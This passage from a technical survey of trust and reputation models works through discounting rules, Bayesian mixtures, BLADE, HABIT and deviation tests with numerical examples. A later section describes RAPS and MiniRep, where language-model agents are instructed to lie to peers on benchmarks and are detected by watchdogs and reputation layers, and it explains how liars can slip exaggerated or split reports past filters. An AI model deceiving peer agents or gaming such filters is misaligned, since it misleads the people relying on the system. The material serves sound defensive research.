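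Hang and colleagues measured prediction error on two networks. One was FilmTrust, in which 538 film fans had given 1,234 ratings of one another. The other was a sample from the web of trust for PGP encryption, in which users vouch for one another's keys. They removed one rating at a time, predicted it from the remaining chains, and compared the prediction with the actual rating. Following all chains up to a fixed length gave more accurate predictions than following only the shortest ones. Selection did not improve accuracy, and in FilmTrust it reduced it, apparently because it discarded too much evidence.

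Multiplying counts and multiplying triples predicted the success rate about equally well, but multiplying counts gave a smaller error in belief. It was also about a thousand times faster, taking 0.12 milliseconds per discount instead of 133, because it needs no numerical search to turn a triple back into counts. The speed advantage is convincing, but the advantage in belief is less so, because belief depends on the number of transactions and the datasets contain only opinions. Hang and colleagues had to invent the counts, for example by turning a rating of 4 out of 10 into (4, 6), and this choice affects the comparison. A correct prediction here also means matching what one user thinks of another, which may differ from how the second user behaves.

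### Reports that give a score and no counts

People rarely report their experience as counts. A teammate is more likely to rate their trust in a robot, perhaps as 75 out of 100, which leaves the client with no number of transactions to discount. *Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) addresses this case with the trust inference and propagation (TIP) model, for teams of several people and several robots.

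TIP moves the client's counts according to the gap between the reported trust and the client's own. Let T be the client's current trust in the robot, T′ the teammate's reported trust, and τ the client's trust in the teammate. The update is

$$r\leftarrow r+k_+\,\tau\,\max(T'-T,0),\qquad s\leftarrow s+k_-\,\tau\,\max(T-T',0),$$

where k₊ and k₋ are step sizes fitted to people's ratings. A more favourable report adds to the good count, and a less favourable one adds to the bad count.

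In the running example, the client's trust is 0.29 and the referrer would report 0.75. If τ is 0.5 and the step size is 1, the client adds 0.23 to its good count and its trust rises to 0.31. A step size of 10 would raise it to 0.46, so the fitted step size controls how strongly a report can affect trust, as the claimed number of transactions does in the other rules. The referrer can't overwhelm the client's own counts by claiming thousands of transactions, because no single report can add more than the step size.

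The missing counts cause other problems. If the teammate's trust equals the client's, the report changes nothing, although agreement from an independent observer should make the client more certain. The client also can't tell a repeated opinion from a new one. With a step size of 1, a teammate who reported 0.75 eighteen times would raise the client's trust from 0.29 to 0.50, even if the teammate had no further experience of the robot. TIP also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is more reasonable for colleagues with a shared task than for strangers in a market.

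Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 30 people, who worked in 15 pairs on a search and detection task with two drones. In *TIP* (2023), an earlier paper on the model, the errors in matching people's trust ratings on a 0-to-1 scale were 0.057 and 0.082 for the two drones, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that used only direct experience. People's trust therefore seemed to respond to their teammates' reports, though the full model's two extra fitted step sizes may account for some of the improvement. The experiment tested whether people update in roughly this way, and a model can predict their trust well even if that trust is a poor guide to the drone's reliability.

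*Autonomous Robots* published a journal version of *TIP* in 2024, and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes the model as the first mathematical framework for such teams. In a later experiment, *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs of friends or strangers with two drones of different reliability over 15 sessions. Trust in the drones spread between teammates in both friend and stranger pairs.

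## What Bayes' rule gives when a referrer may be wrong

The discounting rules produce estimates from 0.30 to 0.50 for the same evidence because none of them starts from a definition of half trusting a referrer. If the client expresses its trust as a probability and also specifies what a dishonest referrer would do, Bayes' rule determines the estimate.

Suppose the client assigns a 0.5 probability, the mean for a referrer at (1, 1), to the referrer being honest. If the referrer is honest, its report of (8, 2) is its true record. Otherwise, it ignores its experience and picks at random from the eleven possible reports on ten transactions, (0, 10) to (10, 0). The client has the usual uniform prior over x, the provider's rate of good outcomes.

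The report alone tells the client nothing about the referrer's honesty. Under the uniform prior, an honest referrer with ten transactions is equally likely to have any of the eleven records, so it reports (8, 2) with probability 1/11, and so does a dishonest one. The probability of honesty stays at 0.5, and the client's belief about the provider is half Beta(9, 3) and half uniform:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\cdot 495\,x^{8}(1-x)^{2}+\tfrac12 .$$

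This *mixture* has a mean of 0.625, halfway between 0.75 and 0.50. It is not a beta distribution, because its density is 1/2 at both x = 0 and x = 1 and peaks at 0.8. The only beta density that is finite and nonzero at both ends is flat.

Now the client brings in its own counts, (1, 4). It multiplies the mixture by the likelihood x(1 − x)⁴ and rescales. The average likelihood under each half is

$$\text{honest: } 495\int_0^1 x^{9}(1-x)^{6}dx = 495\cdot\frac{9!\,6!}{16!}\approx 0.00618,$$

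$$\text{random: } \int_0^1 x(1-x)^{4}dx=\frac{1!\,4!}{6!}\approx 0.03333.$$

The client's record is therefore more than five times as likely if the report was random as it is if the report was honest. Since the two explanations started out equally probable, the probability of honesty is now

$$\frac{0.00618}{0.00618+0.03333}\approx 0.156.$$

Within each half the ordinary beta update applies. If the report was honest, the client should add the counts and use Beta(10, 7), with a mean of 0.588. If it was random, the client should use its own counts alone, Beta(2, 5), with a mean of 0.286. The estimate is the weighted average:

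$$0.156\times 0.588+0.844\times 0.286\approx 0.333.$$

Halving the reported counts gave 0.50, which in the classroom game means an expected gain of half a point. The exact answer is just below the game's threshold of one third, so the client should be almost indifferent.

### Why a fixed discount goes wrong

Halving the counts amounts to averaging the parameters of Beta(9, 3) and Beta(1, 1), which gives Beta(5, 2). The mixture averages the densities instead, so it retains the possibility that the whole report is worthless. The difference is largest when the client's experience contradicts the report.

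| Client's own counts | Own counts alone | Report's counts halved | Mixture | Probability that the report was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| (4, 1) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| (1, 4) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| (10, 40) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.005 |

When the client's record is (4, 1), counting each reported transaction as half a transaction happens to work well. When the record is (1, 4), each should count as about a fourteenth of a transaction, and when it is (10, 40), as almost nothing. No weight fixed in advance suits all three records, because the right weight depends on the client's own experience.

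The mixture also limits the effect of exaggeration. If the referrer claims (80, 20) instead of (8, 2), the estimate from halving the counts rises from 0.50 to 0.74, while the mixture's estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.31. An honest report of a hundred transactions would put the provider's success rate close to 0.8, which would make the client's four failures in five less likely, so the probability that the referrer is honest drops to 0.05. A client with no experience of its own has less protection, but its estimate still cannot exceed 0.65 for a claimed success rate of 80%, however many transactions the referrer claims.

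A second, independent referrer who also reports (8, 2) raises the estimate to 0.42 and the probability that a given report was honest from 0.16 to 0.27, because two referrers who pick reports at random will seldom both pick a favourable one. If the second referrer copied the first, the increase is a mistake.

The figure of 0.16 assumes that the provider's rate is constant and the same for all customers, which leaves only dishonesty and luck to explain the contradiction. If the provider has recently got worse, the client will blame an honest referrer.

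### What the exact answer looks like in general

Muller and Schweitzer work out the general case. In their model, a referrer is honest with a probability that the client estimates from its own record with that referrer. Otherwise the referrer follows a *lying strategy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to false reports and may depend on the true record. They prove that the client's exact belief about the provider is always a weighted sum of beta distributions, one for each record the referrer might really have. In the running example, a dishonest referrer could have any of eleven records, and their eleven distributions average to the flat one.

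They also prove that the client cannot compute this belief without assuming some lying strategy. The choice matters, as the running example shows if the referrer is honest half the time and the client's own counts are (1, 4):

| What the referrer does when it lies | Honesty after the report | Honesty after the client's (1, 4) | Estimate for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any of the eleven reports | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
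| Picks one of the three most favourable reports | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Swaps the good and bad counts | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the referrer's praise lowers the client's estimate of the provider below 0.29, the value from the client's own counts alone. The client's experience suggests that the referrer swapped the counts, in which case the true record was (2, 8).

Muller and Schweitzer want trust models to state what lying strategy they assume, because even models that don't mention one rely on such an assumption. In *A Formal Analysis of Trust Operations*, Muller (2013) adds that once the assumptions are explicit, anyone who disputes a computed trust value must be disputing an assumption.

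The client may also need to know how many transactions pairs of agents usually have. If every student in the classroom game has had only nine turns, a report of eight good outcomes and two bad must be false, but after a hundred turns it is plausible. A marketplace such as eBay can supply this information because it records which sales took place, even when it has no record of how they turned out. The client doesn't need this information if false reports always cover as many transactions as the true ones would have, as the calculation above assumed.

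Muller and Schweitzer also prove that the client can work out one distribution from its own counts and another from each report, then multiply them all together and rescale, which makes the calculation easier to organise. They prove that this does not give a doubtful report too much influence, even though the client first evaluates the report without using its own experience. The multiplication itself reduces the report's weight, which is how 0.50 became 0.16 above. Muller, Liu and Zhang prove in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* (2015) that adding a separate rule to reject reports for disagreeing breaks this property.

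Their result about discounting is the most awkward for existing systems. It shows that the exact belief is almost never a beta distribution unless the referrer always lies or always tells the truth. They say "never", but there are exceptions. If a referrer is honest half the time, swaps the counts otherwise, and reports (1, 0), the two possibilities cancel and leave the uniform distribution, which is a beta. Their proof shows that such an exception disappears as soon as the probability of honesty changes. A model that always returns a beta distribution therefore cannot be exact. This applies to subjective logic, TRAVOS and a similar model called CertainTrust, and to every rule that discounts a report to a smaller pair of counts.

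The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. For a referrer at (1, 1), Jøsang and Ismail's rule gave 0.32 in the running example, very close to the exact 0.33, and Wang and Singh's gave 0.30. This closeness is partly luck, because those rules nearly ignore the report whether or not it agrees with the client's experience. If the client's record were (4, 1), the exact answer would be 0.75, but Jøsang and Ismail's rule would give 0.72, hardly more than the 0.71 from the client's counts alone.

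Under the mixture, the contradictory report also makes the client less certain, raising the standard deviation of its belief from 0.16 to 0.19. *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* sketches a proof that makes this look unavoidable. It argues that no model that both adds evidence and discounts reports can match a client's beliefs if the model's measure of uncertainty satisfies four plausible conditions, one of which is that new evidence never increases uncertainty. The mixture violates that condition here if standard deviation is the measure of uncertainty.

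### Replacing the mixture with one beta distribution

Muller and Schweitzer suggest repairing subjective logic by letting an opinion be a weighted sum of belief triples. However, combining opinions multiplies the number of terms. If each report contributes two possibilities, ten referrers produce 1,024 terms.

A practical compromise is to replace the mixture with the single beta distribution that has the same mean m and variance v. Its two parameters add up to m(1 − m)/v − 1, and their ratio is m to 1 − m. Before the client uses its own counts, the mixture has m = 0.625 and v = 0.0645, which gives approximately Beta(1.65, 0.99). The report of ten transactions then counts for about two thirds of one transaction. Adding the client's own counts, (1, 4), gives an estimate of 0.35, compared with the exact 0.33.

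The client gets a better approximation by fitting the beta distribution after combining the evidence, because the mean is then exact. The result is about Beta(1.74, 3.48), which is equivalent to 3.2 transactions. This is fewer than the five the client has had itself, as it should be, because the report made the client less certain.

The fitted distribution no longer contains the probability that the report was honest. Suppose the client's next five transactions all go well, bringing its record to (6, 4). The full mixture would raise the probability of honesty back to 0.58 and give an estimate of 0.64. A client that kept only the fitted beta would get 0.66. The error is small here, but that client can no longer tell that the referrer may have been right.

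### BLADE: learning what a referrer's reports mean

So far the client has had to assume a lying strategy. If the client and the referrer have both dealt with several of the same providers, the client can estimate the referrer's reporting habits instead. Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, do this with the BLADE model, in which the client learns, for each referrer, the probability of each rating given what the provider did.

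In their example, a buyer has had ten deliveries from a seller, nine on time and one late. A referrer rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer learns that "unsatisfied" from this referrer tends to mean "on time". When the referrer then gives an unfamiliar seller nine "satisfied" ratings out of ten, the buyer concludes that the seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the referrer is lying. The referrer may instead be rating only the condition of the goods, and the sellers who pack carefully may also ship late.

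The running example shows how much information there can be in a consistently false report. Suppose the client has already learned the referrer's habits with near certainty:

| Referrer's habit | Reports "good" after a good transaction | Reports "good" after a bad one | What (8, 2) is worth | Estimate with the client's (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | always | never | (8, 2) | 0.59 |
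| Inverts the truth | never | always | (2, 8) | 0.24 |
| Answers at random | half the time | half the time | nothing | 0.29 |

A discounting rule would treat the second referrer like the third and discard good evidence from ten transactions. A referrer who usually inverts the truth is still useful, but less useful than one who always does.

Regan and colleagues tested BLADE in a simulated market with 20 referrers, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 it had never dealt with. Each referrer's opinion of a seller was based on 20 transactions. As the share of deceptive referrers rose from none to all, BLADE's error stayed the same, while the errors of TRAVOS and of a version of the Beta Reputation System that discards minority opinions increased. With noisy referrers, all three models got worse by about the same amount.

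The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because every deceptive referrer in the simulation reported the exact opposite of what it had seen, which is the easiest kind of lie for BLADE to decode. A more careful liar would report accurately on every seller except an accomplice, and BLADE would then accept its praise of the accomplice almost at face value. Regan and colleagues recognise this and reply that a buyer normally consults many referrers, so a single colluder has little effect. That is reasonable, but the argument doesn't hold for a group of colluders.

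BLADE's treatment of mixtures is also a problem. When the client can't be sure whether a rating refers to a good or a bad transaction, the exact belief becomes a mixture whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of ratings. BLADE replaces the mixture with a single distribution by averaging the parameters. This preserves the mean, because every term in the mixture rests on the same number of observations, but it doesn't preserve the spread. Regan and colleagues say that this is not really an approximation, since their calculations use only means, but the next update depends on the spread.

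If a referrer answers at random, each of its ratings should leave a uniform belief unchanged. The exact mixture does this, because half Beta(2, 1) and half Beta(1, 2) add up to the uniform distribution. Averaging the parameters instead gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is narrower, and ten such ratings could give Beta(6, 6). The client would then believe it had ten transactions' worth of evidence that the provider is mediocre, and adding its own (1, 4) would give a mean of 0.41 instead of 0.29. Fitting the variance as well as the mean avoids this error.

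### HABIT: comparing providers instead of transactions

BLADE also has difficulty because it tries to match individual outcomes. The client and the referrer never observe the same transaction, so the client has to guess which rating goes with which outcome. When a seller is good half the time, a truthful referrer, one that inverts its ratings and one that rates at random would all report about (5, 5), so the client learns nothing about any of them from BLADE.

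*An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) presents HABIT, which compares success rates. Its lower level has a separate distribution for each observer's experience of each provider. Its upper level models how the rates different observers experience vary together across providers. If a referrer usually reports (5, 5) for providers the client also finds unreliable, that report is informative. Short reports automatically count for less because the lower level leaves their rates uncertain.

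In the simplest version, the client searches its memory for providers with similar records. It weights each known provider by how closely the client's own counts and the referrer's report for that provider match those for the present one. For each known provider, the client adds its counts for that provider to its counts for the present one. It then takes a weighted average of the results, including a term for the possibility that the present provider is unlike any of them.

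Suppose the client knows one other provider, whom the same referrer also described as (8, 2). With uniform priors and a weighting constant of 1 for the "unlike any of them" term, the estimate for the present provider is 0.38 if the client's own record with the other provider was (8, 2), and 0.24 if it was (2, 8). The second estimate is lower because this referrer's praise has previously gone with bad service, and the client assumes nothing about why.

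This version, based on a statistical model called a Dirichlet process, has an exact formula, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of providers times the number of observers. Long records seldom match closely, so a useful report may have little effect if the client knows only a few providers but knows them very well. A second version assumes that the rates follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so it can generalise between providers that are merely similar. However, it needs random sampling and may take hundreds of samples to combine a report with direct experience.

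Teacy and colleagues compared both versions with BLADE in simulations with a single referrer and up to 250 known providers. HABIT's average error was as little as half of BLADE's. When the referrer's reports were as good as the client's own observations, HABIT always did at least as well as BLADE and outperformed it as the evidence grew. When half the reported observations were random, BLADE did no better than a client that ignored all evidence, while HABIT still improved with more data. BLADE generally needed less data to reach its best performance, but HABIT soon surpassed that performance.

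The prior mattered when reports were completely random. One Gaussian version started with no assumption about whether reports were useful. When it had little evidence about the referrer and then received a report of 148 observations, it inferred correlations that didn't exist and did worse than ignoring all reports. A version that started with a sceptical prior avoided this but learned more slowly from good referrers.

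HABIT was also tested on real response times from 50 web servers hosting news sites. One computer at the University of Southampton acted as the client. Two others on the same network served as reliable referrers, and a fourth, on a rural connection in Ireland, served as a less reliable one. HABIT made accurate predictions even though the response times were continuous and had many extreme values. BLADE would have needed the response times sorted into categories first.

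Neither set of simulations covers a case like (8, 2) against (1, 4), because the client in both had no direct experience of the provider it was judging. Teacy and colleagues left direct experience out because HABIT and BLADE treat it identically. That is true when it is the only evidence, but it doesn't show how well either model handles direct experience that contradicts a referral.

Both models also need the client and the referrer to have several providers in common, and HABIT's advantage in the simulations grew with the number they shared. In a large marketplace, two customers may share one seller or none. The client then has almost no evidence of the referrer's habits, so its estimate depends mostly on the prior it chose, much as the first calculation depended on assuming that liars pick at random.

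## Rejecting reports that disagree with one's own experience

To decide how much a conflicting report should change its estimate, a client needs to know how likely the referrer is to be honest and how a dishonest one would lie. Many systems avoid both questions by using a *deviation test*, which compares the report with what the client already believes and ignores the report or reduces its weight if the two are too far apart. For the client with one good transaction and four bad ones, a test that rejects the report of (8, 2) leaves the estimate at 0.29.

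### Buchegger and Le Boudec's scheme

*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) proposed a test for use in networks where devices relay one another's messages without fixed infrastructure, and some devices fail to forward messages they should. Each device keeps three records about every other device relevant to it. The *first-hand record* counts the behaviour it has observed directly. The *reputation rating* combines those observations with reports from third parties. The *trust rating* estimates how often the other device's reports are false. Buchegger and Le Boudec criticised Jøsang and Ismail's system for using one rating for both behaviour and honesty.

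Devices publish only their first-hand records. When a report arrives, the client compares the report's mean with the mean of its own reputation rating for the provider. The report fails this test if the two differ by a fixed threshold or more. The client then updates its trust in the referrer, counting a failed test as a false report and a passed test as a true one. The client uses the report if it passed or if the client already trusts the referrer. In the simulations, a referrer was trusted if its estimated rate of false reports was below 0.25. To merge the report, the client multiplies the report's beta parameters by a small weight, 0.1 in the simulations, and adds them to its reputation rating.

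In the running example, the difference is 0.46. The client initially estimates a new referrer's rate of false reports at 0.5, so it doesn't trust the referrer and discards the report unless the threshold is above 0.46. If the client did trust the referrer, it would add a tenth of the parameters of Beta(9, 3) to those of its own Beta(2, 5), giving Beta(2.9, 5.3) and an estimate of 0.35. In both cases the client's trust in the referrer falls, although it hasn't yet been established which of them is right.

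Buchegger and Le Boudec recognized that the first witness to report that a device has started misbehaving will contradict everyone else. They therefore decided not to punish devices for apparently false reports, only to give their reports less weight. But this still makes an honest early witness less likely to be believed the next time it gives a warning.

They also considered a liar who distorts its reports only slightly so that they pass. They argue that such reports do little harm, since a report that passes is close to what the client already believes. That holds for one report with a modest count, but the test compares only the means, so a liar can claim any number of transactions. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a liar reports (530, 470). The report passes, and even at a weight of 0.1 it raises the client's estimate from 0.29 to 0.51. A second report of (760, 240) then passes too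 and raises the estimate to 0.63. The scheme slows this down by limiting how often a client considers reports from the same source.

A liar can also tell the truth until the client trusts it, then lie, which Buchegger and Le Boudec call *intoxication*. If the client keeps old reports at full weight, three compatible reports in a row are enough to gain its trust at the 0.25 setting. The liar doesn't need any experience of its own, because it can repeat what others have published. Buchegger and Le Boudec reply that old trust fades, and that truthful reports strengthen the beliefs that the later lie must contradict.

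In simulations with 50 devices, the network detected misbehaving devices considerably faster when it used reports at a weight of 0.1 than when it relied on first-hand observation alone. Buchegger and Le Boudec also varied the share of liars from 10% to 90% and concluded that the scheme keeps wrong classifications low.

### Comparing reports with one another

A client with little experience of its own can compare each report with the rest. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter of this kind to the Beta Reputation System in 2004, which Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The system takes the mean of all ratings of a seller. It then turns each rater's feedback into a beta distribution and discards that feedback if the overall mean falls outside two cut-off points of the distribution, for example the 1st and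 99th percentiles. It repeats the process with the remaining ratings until there are no more raters to exclude. Openfabric, a platform for AI services, describes a statistical filter against unfair ratings in its current documentation.

This filter can exclude the client's own experience. Suppose four referrers each report (8, 2), and the client's own record, (1, 4), is pooled like any other feedback. The total is (33, 12), with a mean of 0.72. The client's distribution, Beta(2, 5), has more than 99% of its probability below 0.72, so the filter discards the client's record and returns an estimate of 0.79. If the four referrers are the seller's accomplices, the filter has discarded the only honest evidence.

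Zhang and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated market and found that it did much worse when most buyers were dishonest, and that raters who submitted many ratings could also distort it. TRAVOS, which evaluates advice by how accurate similar past advice from the same source was, generally did better. The filter did better than TRAVOS only when most buyers were honest and buyers had little experience with sellers, because TRAVOS then had too few past dealings to learn from.

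### RAPS: language-model agents that rate one another

The deviation test has now returned in systems of language-model agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe RAPS, in which several agents work on a question by passing messages. Each agent has a "watchdog", run on the same language model, which marks a peer's message as sound or faulty. The agent also asks other agents for their first-hand ratings of that peer. RAPS keeps Buchegger and Le Boudec's three records and their rule for admitting reports, but its test divides the gap by the combined standard deviation. A report fails if

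$$\frac{|E[\text{report}]-E[\text{current belief}]|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\text{report}]+\mathrm{Var}[\text{current belief}]}}\ \ge\ \delta.$$

This makes the test lenient when either side has little evidence. In the running example the result is

$$\frac{0.750-0.286}{\sqrt{0.0144+0.0255}}\approx 2.3,$$

so a threshold of 2 rejects the report and a threshold of 3 accepts it. Neither is obviously right. If the gap followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would reject about one honest report in twenty, while a threshold of 3 would let through most lies about providers the client barely knows. Li and colleagues don't give the threshold they used, nor the weight at which agents merged the reports.

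Scaling the gap makes exaggeration easier to catch. Claiming (80, 20) instead of (8, 2) raises the scaled gap from 2.3 to 3.1. But a referrer can also lower the scaled gap by claiming less. A report of (4, 1) has a scaled gap of only 1.9, so a referrer could get the same ten transactions past a threshold of 2 by splitting them into two equal reports.

The published rule for trusting referrers is inconsistent. A failed test adds to the first parameter of the referrer's trust rating, so a high mean indicates an unreliable referrer, but RAPS admits referrers whose mean is at or above a threshold. Taken literally, the rule would admit the least reliable referrers. It makes sense if a passed test adds to the first parameter instead, so that a high mean indicates a reliable referrer. This report uses that convention.

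Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after turning some agents into liars by changing their instructions. They ran it with and without the reputation layer:

| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
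| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

With three liars among five agents, the layer raised accuracy by 50 percentage points. The same model answering alone scored 81.7%, so the layer seems to have removed nearly all the harm the liars did. The benefit without liars is much less certain, because the difference between 86.9% and 88.2% is only two of the test's 153 questions.

These results don't show that referrals or the deviation test helped, because the comparison removes the whole layer, including the watchdogs, and a watchdog can often spot a wrong answer by itself. In one trace published by Li and colleagues, a lying agent says that traffic at a standstill is moving at 5 miles per hour. The agent that passed it the problem has a watchdog, which catches the error without asking any other agent. The pseudocode for RAPS contains only the first-hand updates.

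The published settings also suggest that referrals had limited influence. An agent stops sending messages to a peer once its estimate of the peer's rate of faulty messages reaches 0.7. The estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one faulty message and 0.77 after two. If two agents have each seen one faulty message from the same peer, both estimate 0.68. When one merges the other's report, its estimate stays at 0.68 whatever the merge weight, because each report includes its own copy of the uniform prior. The estimate should rise, since two independent observations of bad behaviour are stronger evidence than one. Testing a version of RAPS with watchdogs but no referrals would show how much the referrals contribute.

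### The case against deviation tests

Muller and colleagues argue that deviation tests are a form of confirmation bias, like ignoring the one person who hated a film because nine others loved it. They agree that a report is more likely to be false if it conflicts with the client's experience, but a correct calculation already accounts for this. The mixture, for example, reduced the report's influence without a deviation test.

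Their argument assumes that each agent has a strategy, which sets the probabilities of its actions and can depend only on what that agent has observed. A strategy may be more complicated than a fixed success rate. For example, a seller might deliver small orders and cheat on large ones. They also assume that agents don't collude, so learning one agent's strategy gives the client no information about another's. They treat an opinion about a provider as a probability distribution over its possible strategies, given the evidence. They intend this to cover any model in which opinions predict behaviour and can be updated with new evidence.

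From these premises they prove a *decomposition theorem*, which generalises Muller and Schweitzer's result for the beta model. Let e₁, …, eₙ be pieces of evidence about the provider, each of them either an observation by the client or a report from a different referrer. If the provider's success rate x is the only unknown, the theorem says that

$$p(x\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)\ \propto\ p(x)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid e_j)}{p(x)}.$$

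As in the beta model, the client multiplies opinions that it has formed separately, but here it also divides out the surplus copies of the prior. This works because, for any given behaviour of the provider, one referrer's report has no bearing on another's, so their probabilities multiply. (Two reports from the same referrer do bear on each other if the client is unsure of that referrer's honesty, so the client has to treat them as one piece.)

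This procedure should not include a deviation test. The client evaluates each report on its own, with nothing to compare it against, and multiplies the opinions the same way whether or not they agree. The result is already exact, so a test could only leave it unchanged or make it wrong.

In the running example, the client's own record reduces the probability that the report was honest from 0.50 to 0.16. If the client first makes this update to test the report, and then starts from 0.16 when combining the report with its own record, it uses the same five transactions twice. This error lowers the probability of honesty from 0.16 to 0.03 and the estimate from 0.33 to 0.30.

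A test also makes the result depend on how the client groups its evidence. Muller and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a provider's quality lies in one of ten equal bands between 0 and 1. Half of the referrers name the correct band, and the other half name one of the other nine at random. The client rejects a report if the client currently gives the named band a probability of 5% or less.

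If a client with no earlier evidence receives reports of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72, the first two fall in the lowest band and raise its probability to 90%. That leaves 1.1% for each of the other bands, so the client rejects the third report. Without the rejection test, the third report would cut the lowest band's probability to 83%, and the client would still favour that band. If the client had already had a transaction of quality 0.76 and received a report of 0.43, it would reject the reports of 0.04 and 0.07 and accept the 0.72. A client that forms separate opinions from the two batches and merges them will therefore disagree with one that processes the same five pieces of evidence in order. Without the test, both would reach the same answer.

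In this model, two misleading reports at the start can do lasting damage. The chance that the first two referrers are both wrong and name the same band is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac19=\frac1{36}.$$

From then on the client rejects every report that names the correct band, because it considers that band too unlikely. It accepts only reports that repeat the mistake. Half of all later reports are correct and only one in eighteen names the same wrong band, so a client without a test would soon recover. With the test, the error grows exponentially with the number of reports. (Muller and colleagues measure the error as one divided by the probability density that the client gives to the true quality.)

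The financial cost was smaller. In 10,000 simulated runs, three clients received the same offers, each with a random gain if it went well and a random loss if it did not. One client used every report, another applied the test, and the third ignored all reports. The client that applied the test earned less than the one that used every report, but much more than the one that used none. In 15% to 20% of cases it rejected a report that named the correct band. Yet with ten reports, the first two clients made different decisions in less than 10% of cases, and a larger error in a client's belief reduces its earnings only if it changes the decision.

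The client that used every report also had an advantage few real clients have, since it knew that exactly half of the referrers were honest and how the others chose their reports. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a test makes an exact method worse, but weak evidence about how a test affects methods that are already inexact.

### When a test can still help

Most systems don't do the exact calculation. A client that gives every report a fixed weight can use a deviation test as a crude substitute. The table below compares the test with the exact calculation for a report of (8, 2) from a referrer with a 0.5 probability of honesty. The test rejects reports that differ from the client's own experience by more than two combined standard deviations.

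| Client's own counts | Gap | Report's counts halved | Halved, with test | Exact mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| (4, 1) | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 4) | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| (10, 40) | 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The test brings the client's estimate much closer to the exact answer when its experience contradicts the report, and does not worsen it in the other rows. But the estimate jumps at the threshold. If the client with (1, 4) has one more good transaction, the gap falls to 1.9 and the report passes the test. The estimate then rises from 0.29 to 0.54, while the exact answer rises only from 0.33 to 0.44.

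Muller and colleagues accept that a test can improve a rule of thumb, and say that one improved the Beta Reputation System. But they ask anyone who proposes such a test to show that it is better than the alternatives, not just better than no filter. The RAPS results don't meet this standard, since they only compare having the reputation layer with not having it.

A test can help a client that may not know how honest its referrers are. The theorem allows for this uncertainty, but the client still has to choose a starting probability, and it may choose badly. In the running example, the exact estimate is 0.29 if 5% of referrers are honest, 0.33 if half are and 0.52 if 95% are. A test that rejects the report returns 0.29 in every case, which protects a client that has overestimated its referrers but produces a large error if they are mostly honest. Where most people report truthfully, the client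 would do better to collect evidence about its referrers.

Collusion is a more serious difficulty because the theorem assumes there is none. If referrers coordinate their reports, the client can no longer evaluate each report separately. However, Muller and colleagues prove that the client can still separate its own observations from the reports taken as a whole. Rejecting reports because they conflict with one's own experience is therefore a mistake even when referrers collude. The result leaves open only the comparison of reports with one another.

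Muller and colleagues doubt that simple comparisons help against collusion, though they admit they have no proof. If a system gives more weight to common opinions, colluders will all say the same thing, and the system will work worst against the largest groups. A provider could also treat some customers badly on purpose, so that their honest complaints look like collusion. Muller and colleagues recommend algorithms that look for coalitions directly.

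*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for connected vehicles, where a car may rely on a roadside sensor to tell it about a gap in traffic. When reports conflict, the system groups similar ones, takes the largest group as its reference and lowers its trust in the sources that disagree with it. It doesn't rely on past records because a sensor with an excellent history can fail without warning. The method needs an honest majority nearby, so as a safeguard it adds a few trusted hidden observers, which take measurements but publish them only if they detect misbehaviour. Attackers can then never be sure that they outnumber the honest sources.

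*MiniRep* limits the influence of agents that run on the same language model, so that ten copies of one model don't count as ten independent sources. On a set of mathematics problems with malicious agents, it averaged 62.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven other methods, including the beta rule. It also checks each answer with a small verifier model, so the result doesn't show how much the limit alone contributes. The limit depends on a reliable record of which model each agent uses.

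The remaining argument for tests is that they need little memory and computation. A device in Buchegger and Le Boudec's network stores two numbers per rating, while an exact mixture doubles in size with each referrer. But the decomposition theorem also lets the client avoid this doubling by storing its belief as a list of densities at, say, a hundred values of x, and multiplying each entry by the corresponding density from each new report. With twenty referrers, that takes only 2,000 multiplications. The argument for tests is stronger when the client has to estimate many unknowns at once, because the list then grows very quickly.

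### Judging the report and judging the referrer

A client can still learn which referrers to believe, because the theorem lets it use everything it knows about a referrer from *other* providers. If a referrer praised three other providers who then cheated the client, the client should give little weight to the referrer's praise of this provider, whatever the client's own record with this provider.

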